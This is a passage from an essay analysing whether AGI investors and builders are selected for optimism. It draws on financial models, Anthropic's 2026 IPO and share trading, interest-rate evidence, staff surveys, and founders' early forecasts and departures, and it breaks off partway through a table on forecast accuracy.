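Buyers who understand this have a reason to bid less. Suppose the ten investors share a common prior and are all estimating the same future value, with each estimate as likely to be too high as too low. An investor who estimated 80 and learns she is one of only three buyers should realise that the other seven reached lower figures, and cut her bid towards 55. She is in much the same position as a racer whose rivals have all quit. In a model Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia published in 1987, traders allow for the bad news that short sellers can't act on, so limits on short selling don't raise prices on average.

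Investors with differing priors may not make this correction. A buyer whose own valuation is 80, and who attributes the other seven's low valuations to pessimistic priors, will pay 75 even knowing that the average valuation is 55. Miller's effect should therefore be strongest for companies whose prospects depend on something nobody has done before. It should also be strong for private companies, because sceptics can decline to invest in them but usually cannot short them.

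### One enthusiastic partner

Venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in young companies, sometimes deliberately let one partner who believes in a company decide whether to fund it. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2024), in *Catching outliers*, found that the investment committees of major firms approve an early-stage investment if one partner champions it, but use majority voting for later-stage investments. The partners say they use the early-stage rule because it helps them "catch outliers".

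In Malenko and colleagues' model, each partner sees a different aspect of a project, and the best projects excel in some respects but are flawed in others. An invented example shows why the size of the rare successes matters. A firm with five partners considers 1,000 proposals and can put $1 million into each. Ten will be great successes, but each has obvious flaws, and only one partner has the expertise to recognise its strength. The other 990 will fail. Partners without the relevant expertise like a proposal by mistake 10% of the time, independently of one another.

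| | One champion is enough | Three of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Successes funded, on average | 10 | 0.5 |
| Failures funded, on average | 405 | 8.5 |
| Profit if a success returns $100 million | $585 million | $43 million |
| Profit if a success returns $20 million | −$215 million | $1.5 million |

When successes are very large, letting one partner approve a deal they champion earns far more, even though nearly 98% of the deals approved this way fail. The same rule is ruinous when successes are more modest. Malenko and colleagues find more generally that this rule is best when a few projects are worth enormously more than the rest, as in early-stage investing, and that more consensus is better otherwise. An earlier version of their paper, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), adds that the partners must share goals, since otherwise they would champion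 pet projects.

The best rule also depends on why the partners disagree. If all five were judging the same thing with the same information, the champion would be whoever erred most in the project's favour. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which an action happens too often because any one of several people can take it alone. Investors judging whether AGI is feasible within ten years may be closer to this case than partners with different expertise are. No committee decides for the world's investors, so a rich believer can act as champion even where a majority rule would be wiser.

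Venture investors have some skill at choosing startups. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examines more than 8,000 deals considered by one early-stage firm. The deals the firm investigated more closely did better, but only 32% of the companies it invested in went on to raise over $10 million, and 13% raised over $25 million. The quality of the team predicted which startups got their first funding, while the market and the product better explained large later financings and long-term success. In *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"* (2025), Ramana Nanda describes a study that used algorithms to analyze over 120,000 French startups founded between 1998 and 2010. It found that venture investors systematically backed some companies that would predictably do badly and missed some that would predictably succeed. Some of the bad choices could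 result from trying to catch outliers, but that would not explain the missed successes.

### How optimistic founders raise money

Founders choose investors too, and optimism affects which terms they accept. In *The Borrower's Curse* (1996), David de Meza and Clive Southey assumed that banks judge new businesses realistically and that most people who start them are over-optimistic. They argued that these assumptions could explain why so many small firms fail, why their owners rely on bank loans instead of selling shares, and why banks ration credit.

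Optimism changes how a founder prefers to finance a project. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 300 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The bank thinks it has a 50% chance of working, and the founder thinks 80%. Without collateral, the bank needs a repayment of 200 on success to break even, so the founder expects to pay 160 on average. If she pledges assets worth 50, which the bank keeps if the project fails, the bank can accept 150 on success, and she expects to pay 130. If she uses her own savings, she pays 100. She therefore uses her savings first and then pledges her assets. A founder who agreed with the bank would expect to pay 100 in every case, and if she disliked risk, she would prefer the bank to bear the loss. So the founders most willing to stake their own property don't always have the best projects.

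Landier and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, study how soon an entrepreneur's loan should fall due. In their model, optimistic entrepreneurs choose short-term debt and realistic ones choose long-term debt. Short-term debt lets optimists bet on their own success and lets investors force a change of plan if things go badly.

Suppose an investor lends 100 and thinks good and bad early sales are equally likely. If sales are bad, he can recover 80 by taking control and changing the product, but only 40 if the founder sticks to her original plan. To break even, he needs 120 back when sales are good if he makes a short-term loan that gives him control, and 160 if he makes a long-term loan. A founder who is 90% sure of good sales expects the short-term loan to save her 40, and thinks she is unlikely to lose control. A realist has more reason to value the long-term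 loan, which spreads her returns more evenly between good and bad outcomes.

Landier and Thesmar found that French entrepreneurs with over-optimistic forecasts tended to use more short-term debt, even after accounting for each firm's risk. The entrepreneurs' forecasting errors also tended to persist. Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* reports that optimists with short-term debt tended to perform better. This is consistent with investors correcting their plans, but investors may also have offered such loans to better firms. Loan conditions can also allow investors to correct a borrower's plans. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) explains that lenders often gain control rights when a borrower's earnings fall below an agreed threshold.

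### Investors who bet on AGI

Masayoshi Son, the founder and largest shareholder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that an AI 10,000 times smarter than a human brain would exist by 2035. In March 2025 SoftBank announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with other investors providing $10 billion of that. That November it disclosed that it had sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion while it was raising money to invest in OpenAI.

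Son's past investments include an extreme success and an extreme failure. SoftBank's $20 million stake in the Chinese internet company Alibaba, bought in 2000, grew to tens of billions of dollars, while the office company WeWork went bankrupt after SoftBank had invested more than $10 billion in it. An investor with that record could rationally accept many failures for one success like Alibaba. But his OpenAI investment depends only partly on his forecast, because OpenAI already sells products and could be profitable without building anything like the AI he described.

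Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said it would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. Reuters reported in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a further $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The second sum bought only about 6% of the company, so a few buyers were enough to set the price, as with Miller's three shares. Those buyers had no product to examine and had to rely heavily on the team. Jang and Kaplan found that the team is a better guide to who gets funded than to who succeeds.

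Large technology companies justify their AI spending by pointing to the risk of investing too little. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that this risk was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of doing too little was higher. Neither argument requires believing that success is likely. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving soon could accept both, if missing it would be harmful enough.

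### Reasons to invest without believing

Protecting an existing business can be reason enough to invest. Suppose a project costs 30 and pays 100 if it succeeds. An outsider who cares only about the average return needs to believe the project has at least a 30% chance of success. A large company that would also lose 300 of its existing business if a rival got there first has 400 at stake, so it should invest if it believes the chance is at least 7.5%. Anyone who didn't know about the threat to its existing business would think the company was confident the project would succeed.

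Companies that sell to the business they fund have another reason to invest. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Suppose a supplier invests $10 million in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, and that these sales would not otherwise have happened. If $7 million of that is profit, the supplier has risked only $3 million. If its stake would be worth $50 million on success, the supplier needs to believe the chance of success is at least 6% to justify investing, while an ordinary investor would need to believe it is at least 20%.

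Fund managers can profit from projects that lose their clients money. A common arrangement pays them about 2% of the fund each year, regardless of results, and 20% of any profit. For example, a fund of 100 might have a choice between a certain profit of 50 and a long shot with a 10% chance of turning the 100 into 800, otherwise losing everything. The long shot loses 20 on average, but the manager's share of profits averages 14, compared with 10 for the safe choice, because the manager shares in the gains but not the losses.

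Some investors may plan to sell before anyone finds out whether the goal is feasible. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that buyers may pay more for a share than any of them thinks it would be worth if they had to keep it, because each hopes to sell to someone who later becomes more optimistic. An investor who bought into Safe Superintelligence at a $5 billion valuation needed only to expect that others would be more optimistic seven months later.

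The most convincing evidence of a funder's belief would be for the funder to state a probability of success, as Manski proposed for choices in general, and make an investment that pays only if the goal is reached. Son has given a date and staked a large part of his company. Most other funders' investments show only that the cost was outweighed by a combination of belief, self-protection, sales, fees and hopes of resale.

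### Can sceptics bet against Anthropic?

Until November 2026, an investor who thought Anthropic overvalued could do little but stay away. The company filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told prospective buyers in a promotional video that "we can create an age of miracles", though he added that the company had to manage the technology's risks, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), compared with the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May.

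Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50. A comment in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the jump and the volatility unsurprising given "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell as low as $73.85 in the following days but were back at $109.92 on 2 December (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*).

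Sceptics can now bet against Anthropic in several ways. Within days of the shares' debut, Leverage Shares by Themes' *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026) was promoting short selling, put options (which give the right to sell at a fixed price) and two funds that gain when the shares fall. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tradr launches ANTT and ANTZ* (2026) reported that another fund opened on 23 November. It charges 1.49% and aims to pay twice the shares' daily fall. The exchange operator CME plans to add futures on 21 December, giving both sceptics and believers another way to bet on the price.

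Many traders took up the offer. FitzGerald's *The "Jensen Effect"* (2026) quotes the Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas as saying he had never before seen funds that bet against a single company draw more interest than funds that bet on it. Professional analysts were much more hopeful. Moadel counts 14 recommendations to buy the shares and three to hold them, and reports none to sell.

An investor who thinks AGI is far off would still find it hard to bet against Anthropic, since the bet could take years to pay off. The daily funds suit bets held for a short time. If the shares rise 10% one day and fall 10% the next, a fund that doubles the daily movement loses 4%, whether it bets on a rise or a fall. A short seller who borrows shares directly can also run out of money before being proved right. One who sold at $81.91 in late November would have been down by about a third a week later.

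The supply of shares is small as well. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion of its 13.4 billion shares, about 8.4%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Up to 315 million more, held by staff and other insiders, became eligible for sale on the first day. Lock-up agreements prevent the remaining holders from selling until set dates. The first release, of up to 303 million shares, is due on 15 December, and by 2 February about 2.75 billion shares, a fifth of the company, could be on the market. If Miller is right, the price will then depend on less optimistic buyers than it does now, although buyers who read the prospectus should already have allowed for this.

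The share price so far doesn't show whether Miller's effect was at work. The shares fell as new ways to bet against them appeared, which fits his argument. But American share indexes had reached seven-month lows on the day of the debut, and the later recovery came when sceptics could trade more easily than before. Some buyers were also committed optimists. The fund manager Cathie Wood's firm ARK bought $90.8 million of the shares as they fell, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

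Sceptics who bet against Anthropic would gain no say in what it does, even if the bet succeeded. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects a majority of the company's board, and that a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggests that these arrangements and the coming supply of shares may have contributed to the fall in the share price in the first week.

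Sceptics can make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by lowering its share price. To raise another $50 billion at $110 a share, the company would have to issue about 455 million shares, or 3.4% of its existing shares. At $40 it would have to issue 1.25 billion, or 9.3%. A lower price would also make its shares less useful for paying staff. But the company has already raised $119.5 billion, which will keep it going for some time whatever the share price, and new shares would not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

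Landier and Thesmar recommend nearly the opposite for optimistic founders, with investors taking over when results disappoint. Buyers may have accepted this arrangement because they were as hopeful as the founders, or because they thought the founders' judgement was worth more than control. If the founders persist too long, shareholders can sell their shares but cannot make them stop.

### What interest rates reveal

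Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of belief in AGI, because investors who think AGI is impossible could still expect the company to earn a fortune from ordinary software. Others could expect AGI within five years but think competition or regulation will leave the company little profit. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking instead at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

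People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect that everyone may be dead. Either belief, if widespread, should push long-term real interest rates up. In a simple version of the standard model, the real rate is

r = ρ + g + x,

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption and x is the yearly probability of extinction. If impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 2% for twenty years and then, thanks to AI, 30% for ten, the thirty-year rate would be 12.3%.

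In an earlier essay, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term interest rates that markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within thirty years. Bond prices are a useful check on AI investors because they are less subject to Miller's effect. The supply of government bonds is vast and shorting them is cheap, so a few enthusiasts can't set the price. For the same reason, Son could be completely convinced that transformative AI was coming soon without moving interest rates.

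Low rates also don't rule out investors giving fast growth a substantial chance. Suppose they give it a 20% chance and ordinary growth an 80% chance. In the same model, the thirty-year rate rises only from 3% to 3.7%, because investors value a bond's payment most in the future where they are not rich, so that future mostly determines its price. At 50%, the rate would be 5.1%. Government borrowing or something else could easily cause a rise of 0.7 points, so an observer could not confidently infer a 20% belief from the bond market. People who fear extinction also have little incentive to bet on it, since they would have no time to spend the winnings.

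Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided part of this problem by looking at changes in rates instead of levels. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they measured how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had led investors to believe that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts, came to think extreme outcomes less likely, or both.

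This can be reconciled with the enthusiasm of AI investors. An impressive release could still fall short of what bondholders had expected, and yields would then fall even if bondholders thought AGI fairly likely. The model also treats the whole economy as one typical person. If investors thought AI would make shareholders rich and put many other people out of work, worried workers might save more, which would lower rates even as expected growth rose. The averages are less certain than those from a study of thousands of events, because there were few major releases in those two years and other economic news also moves yields over a period of weeks. None of the releases is recent enough to show what bondholders expected by the time Anthropic went public.

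## Are the people building AGI selected for believing it is near?

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive come mostly from people who chose to work on AI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a mid-2010s essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, explains how that choice could skew the forecasts. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as how hopeful they are in general. Hopeful people are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI in particular. AI researchers would then forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned as much about AI, and AGI researchers would forecast earlier dates still.

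The evidence came from public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, had collected. The median AGI researcher in the set was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People outside the field seemed to expect a still longer wait, but there were few of them. The statements made since 2000 included 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from anyone else.

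AI Impacts thought the gaps between groups' forecasts set a rough upper limit on selection bias, and that most of the bias was in the smaller, selected group. Suppose 100 researchers expect human-level AI in 50 years on average. The ten most hopeful, who average 32 years, go to work on AGI, and the other 90 average 52. The gap is 20 years, but the AGI researchers are 18 years from the overall average and the rest are only two years from it. Someone who then collects ten forecasts from each group gets an average of 42 years instead of 50. Actual surveys had sampled researchers in a similarly uneven way. About 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of that 80% targeted AGI researchers.

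AI Impacts also gave the main reason to doubt that selection explains the gap, which is that AGI researchers might expect earlier dates because they know more. Wishful thinking after people join the field could also produce the gap. Events have since tested many of the predictions, but we can't tell from a forecaster's accuracy whether a hopeful temperament led them into the field.

The June 2026 forecasts in the first section only partly fit the argument. Experts expected AI to master day-long software tasks earlier than the public did, as the argument predicts. But superforecasters, who were not selected for enthusiasm about AI, expected it even earlier.

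### What Anthropic's staff expect

The best current evidence comes from a survey by Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October. Park's Korean account of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives further figures and describes the sampling.

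| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' time |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
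| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

The survey listed eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. Staff and the public agreed much more closely about what AI could already do than about what it would be able to do by 2030. So staff expect faster progress than the public does, despite having a similar view of what today's systems can do.

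Differences between the samples affect the comparison. The researchers weighted the public sample, which came from an opt-in online panel, to match the adult population, but they did not weight the staff sample. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the company's headcount in November at more than 5,000. If it was near that in August, only about a quarter of the staff answered, and those who did may have been the keenest. The public could also answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. Counting those people as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%.

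The public's answers can also change quickly. In a second survey of 7,613 adults in late September, the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

The survey doesn't ask directly about AGI. Someone could expect AI to make a great discovery in chemistry by 2030 but still be unable to do most intellectual work. The question about respondents' own jobs comes closer, but a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse in Ohio are forecasting the automation of different work.

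Insiders outside this company also disagree with the public. In September 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center about its surveys of American adults and AI experts, which showed a "night and day" gap between a wary public and optimistic insiders. But that optimism was largely about whether AI will do good, and someone can expect AGI soon and still dread it.

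### How much selection would it take?

Among Anthropic staff, 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. If selection explained the whole difference, and working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind, an adult who expects the discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as one who doesn't. That figure is the ratio of the odds for staff (0.91 / 0.09, or about 10) to the odds for adults (0.39 / 0.61, or about 0.64).

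American adults are the wrong comparison because Anthropic hires mostly from people with unusual technical or professional skills, many of whom used AI heavily before they applied. If 75% of such people already expected the discovery, a believer would need to be only 3.4 times as likely to join as an equally qualified doubter. Nobody has published the figure for people Anthropic might have hired but didn't, so the size of the selection effect is unknown.

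Sacher and colleagues favour a different explanation: staff have had more experience of what AI can do. They point out that among both staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to agree about how AI affects jobs, while disagreeing about how capable it will become. But selection would produce the same pattern, because if Anthropic attracted people who expect fast progress and otherwise think like everyone else, they too would connect automation with unemployment as the public does.

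A companion report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that staff have unusual experience. It found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Tracked over time, individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools.

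This last comparison is better than one between employees, because differences in temperament can't explain a change within one person. But it measures output rather than belief. A newcomer who sees her output double might come to expect faster progress, or she might already have expected it when she applied. To tell which, the researchers would need to ask the same people about their expectations before and after they began using the tools.

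### Hiring, learning, money and company culture

Anthropic's early hiring probably favoured people who already expected powerful AI. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good and whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. Few people devote a career to the dangers of a technology they think is centuries away.

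Before joining Anthropic in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, where his team investigated whether transformative AI might come soon. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses they examined: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He had taken those ideas seriously since 2019.

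The company also screens for motive. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers ask candidates a blunt question about money. This question could favour people who believe in the company's mission, and therefore people who think powerful AI is close, but it could equally favour people who know what the interviewer wants to hear.

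Money could also shape beliefs after someone joins. Anthropic is worth around a trillion dollars. Staff who own shares benefit if it builds powerful AI soon, and people tend to find welcome conclusions convincing. Social pressure could do the same. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post on how Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post credits him with establishing a "constellation of beliefs". A doubter there might adopt the common view or just keep quiet.

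These explanations predict different things about the same person at different times.

| Explanation | Belief on the day of hiring | Belief during employment | Belief after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at hiring | Already higher than that of similar people elsewhere | Changes little | Stays high |
| Learning on the job | Same as that of similar people elsewhere | Rises with use of the newest tools | Stays high |
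| Financial interest | Same as that of similar people elsewhere | Rises with the value of shares held | Falls once the shares are sold |
| Social pressure | Same as that of similar people elsewhere | Moves towards colleagues' views, more so when answers aren't anonymous | Drifts back |

Anthropic could collect most of this by asking all applicants, including those it rejects, for their forecasts, and asking them again every six months, even after those it hired have left. In the August 2026 survey, each employee was asked once.

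Length of service gives a partial test. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If the survey's respondents had the same median tenure, the longer-serving half could account for at most 50 percentage points of the 91% of respondents who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The other 41 points would have to come from the newer half, so at least 82% of the newer half must have expected it too. In that case, long experience at Anthropic can't be what convinced most of them.

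They may not have held this belief when they arrived. Nine months is a long time to work with AI agents in 2026, and social pressure can change minds within weeks. Many will also have learned at their previous jobs what they might otherwise have learned at Anthropic. Still, the bound makes hiring, or something soon after it, a more likely explanation than a slow change of mind.

Breaking the answers down by length of service would still give a result that is hard to interpret, because people who joined earlier have usually gained more from their shares. If belief rose with length of service, either learning or money could be the reason. Comparing people who joined in the same month but have different amounts of stock would separate the two.

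The departure of doubters can't explain much of the gap either, because the staff are so new. Suppose 80% of a group of recruits expect the discovery, and over the next year 10% of these believers and 30% of the doubters leave. Of every 100 recruits, 72 believers and 14 doubters remain, so the believers' share rises only to 84%. When a company is hiring quickly, new staff also replace old staff before departures have had long to change the share of believers.

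### What the founders believed at the start

Founders are easier to study than staff because some of them wrote down their expectations before anyone had a reason to ask. These records are better evidence than their memories, since a founder whose company succeeded may wrongly remember always having been sure it would.

In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that for about ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. A more careful estimate had given 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has often said that they planned DeepMind as a twenty-year project. That agrees with Legg's dates, but it is a later recollection.

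OpenAI's founders were much vaguer about timing. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that it was very hard to know how close machines were to surpassing human intelligence. In May he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When the founders announced the company that December, they wrote that AI's history of surprises made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

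Someone can start an AGI company on that basis without thinking that AGI is near. Under the first section's rule for staying in a race, a prize of 40 required a belief of at least 25%, so a prize ten times as large requires only 2.5%. A founder who thinks human-level AI would be among the most important events in history needs only to think it might come soon, and the fear that Google would otherwise control it raises the stakes further.

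Anthropic's founders took a similar position in public but gave a rough date. The company's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, said they had founded it because they believed AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this could start "perhaps in the coming decade". Anthropic admitted that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong, but thought there was enough evidence to prepare seriously for the possibility.

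That statement appeared two years after the company began and a few months after ChatGPT had made many other people more hopeful, so it is imperfect evidence of what the founders thought in 2021. A paper that several of them published in January 2020, while still at OpenAI, is more useful. It reported measurements showing that language models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. These founders' confidence in scaling up models came at least partly from experiments they ran before starting the company.

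In July 2023, before he started Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever wrote with Jan Leike, then his colleague at OpenAI, that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. The company launched in June 2024 with the claim that superintelligence was within reach, and it refuses to build anything else. Even so, in November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to twenty years away, which could mean as late as 2045.

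The founders of the four companies differed in how near they thought AGI was. Legg gave a date that most AI researchers in 2009 would have thought far too early. Sutskever and Anthropic's founders thought it could arrive within a decade, and OpenAI's founders declined to guess. They all believed that AGI was possible and might come soon enough to be worth working on directly. That is weaker than believing it is near, but it was an unusual view when DeepMind and OpenAI began.

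We know these founders' early views because their companies became important. Others with similar hopes did less well. Vicarious, a Californian company that also began in 2010 and aimed at human-level AI, turned to robotics, and Alphabet bought it in 2022. Successful companies tend to have founders who picked a method that worked, so a list of them can't show how many other people expected AGI just as soon but chose the wrong method.

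### Who left, and why

If races sort people by belief, some founders and companies should have left the AGI race because they stopped believing in AGI. Most of the best-known departures had other causes.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he emailed his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in how it worked and what it could spend. He still believed in the goal after losing faith in the team, and in 2023 he started his own AI company, xAI.

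In 2024 three well-funded startups gave up trying to build the most capable models. The first, Inflection, had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a personal AI assistant. In March 2024 two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, went to Microsoft with most of the staff, and Microsoft paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection then turned to business customers, and that November its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that it had stopped trying to compete on next-generation models. Suleyman formed a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025.

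Adept set out in 2022 to build what it called useful general intelligence, through software agents that could operate a computer. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues moved to Amazon. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for its own models, leaving less for its agents. Luan then led a laboratory at Amazon with AGI in its name.

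Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google in August 2024 under a licensing deal that the Wall Street Journal put at $2.7 billion. Character.AI said that it had once needed to build everything itself to pursue personalised superintelligence, but that good models were now available from others. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

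Cost seems to have been the main cause in all three cases. A company that has just sold its technology is unlikely to announce that it has lost faith in that technology, so its explanation deserves some suspicion. The founders' next jobs are more convincing evidence, because they all went to work on the same goal for employers that could afford it. This is not conclusive either, because a founder who moves to Google no longer has to find the money for the next model, so she can carry on with a weaker belief than she needed to run a startup.

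Rising costs can make a firm believer leave the race without changing her mind. In the first section's example, a year of racing costs 3 and the cutoff is 25%. If the cost rises to 9 because rivals are buying far more computing power, the cutoff rises to 75%. A founder who is still 60% sure that the goal is feasible should then leave. The others can infer from her departure that the race has become expensive, but they already know that.

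Yann LeCun left Meta for a different reason. He had led AI research at the company, formerly Facebook, since 2013, and had argued in print since 2022 that human-level AI would need systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He thought language models could not do this well enough. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start AMI Labs, a company that would build systems that could. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

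LeCun's disagreement with his rivals was mainly about method. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which he said was not far from Altman's estimate of several thousand days. He added that it could take much longer. LeCun thought language models were unlikely to get there and his own approach was more likely to, so he switched approaches and stayed in the race. Disputes inside Meta may have hastened the switch. In 2025 the company had reorganised its AI work around a new superintelligence laboratory under Alexandr Wang, whose priorities differed from LeCun's.

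Companies have changed approaches too. OpenAI closed its robotics team around 2020 because it found data for training robots too scarce, and put its effort into methods with more data to learn from. It returned to robotics a few years later. Nothing about the decision to close the team suggests that OpenAI had become less hopeful about AGI.

When people leave over method, each company can become more confident even if nobody gives up on the goal. If someone who doubts language models leaves a company building them, the people who remain agree more about language models, while nearly everyone at the doubter's new company agrees about the alternative. The confidence inside either company is therefore weak evidence that its method will work.

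Several people who left OpenAI started competing companies. Nolan reports that seven former employees founded Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI. People who resign over safety also seldom think AGI is impossible, since they would then have little reason to fear that a company will build it.

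In these cases, most pessimists never joined the race. Legg held his early date for a decade before DeepMind existed, Anthropic recruited its first staff from a community that already took powerful AI seriously, and the prominent people who quit a company usually went to another with the same goal. There is much less evidence about ordinary employees. An engineer can stop believing in AGI and take a job at a bank without publicly explaining why, and no frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models of its time, has published the beliefs of people who left.

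That affects what those who remain can learn from the doubters' absence. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, firms share a prior and each has private evidence, so a rival that never enters is especially bad news. Most researchers who ignored AGI in 2010 had no private evidence about it. They had the same published results as Legg and thought them less promising. He therefore learned little from their staying out that he could not already read in their papers, though it did leave him with colleagues who mostly agreed with him.

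## Have the optimists' forecasts about AI been more accurate?

Over the past two years, AI has mostly advanced faster than people forecast, so those who expected fast progress have usually been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of results with what four groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies expected it slightly too early. Todd thinks that someone who heard a leader predict something within six months, and instead expected it in six to 18 months, would have done pretty well.

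Todd was also grading his own forecasts. In a March 2025 article, he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. That August he joined the panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys. The forecasts he graded came mainly from his article and the panel's questions. He compared his own answers and the panel's typical answers with the latest figures, and checked whether the results fell within the ranges he had given.

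FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
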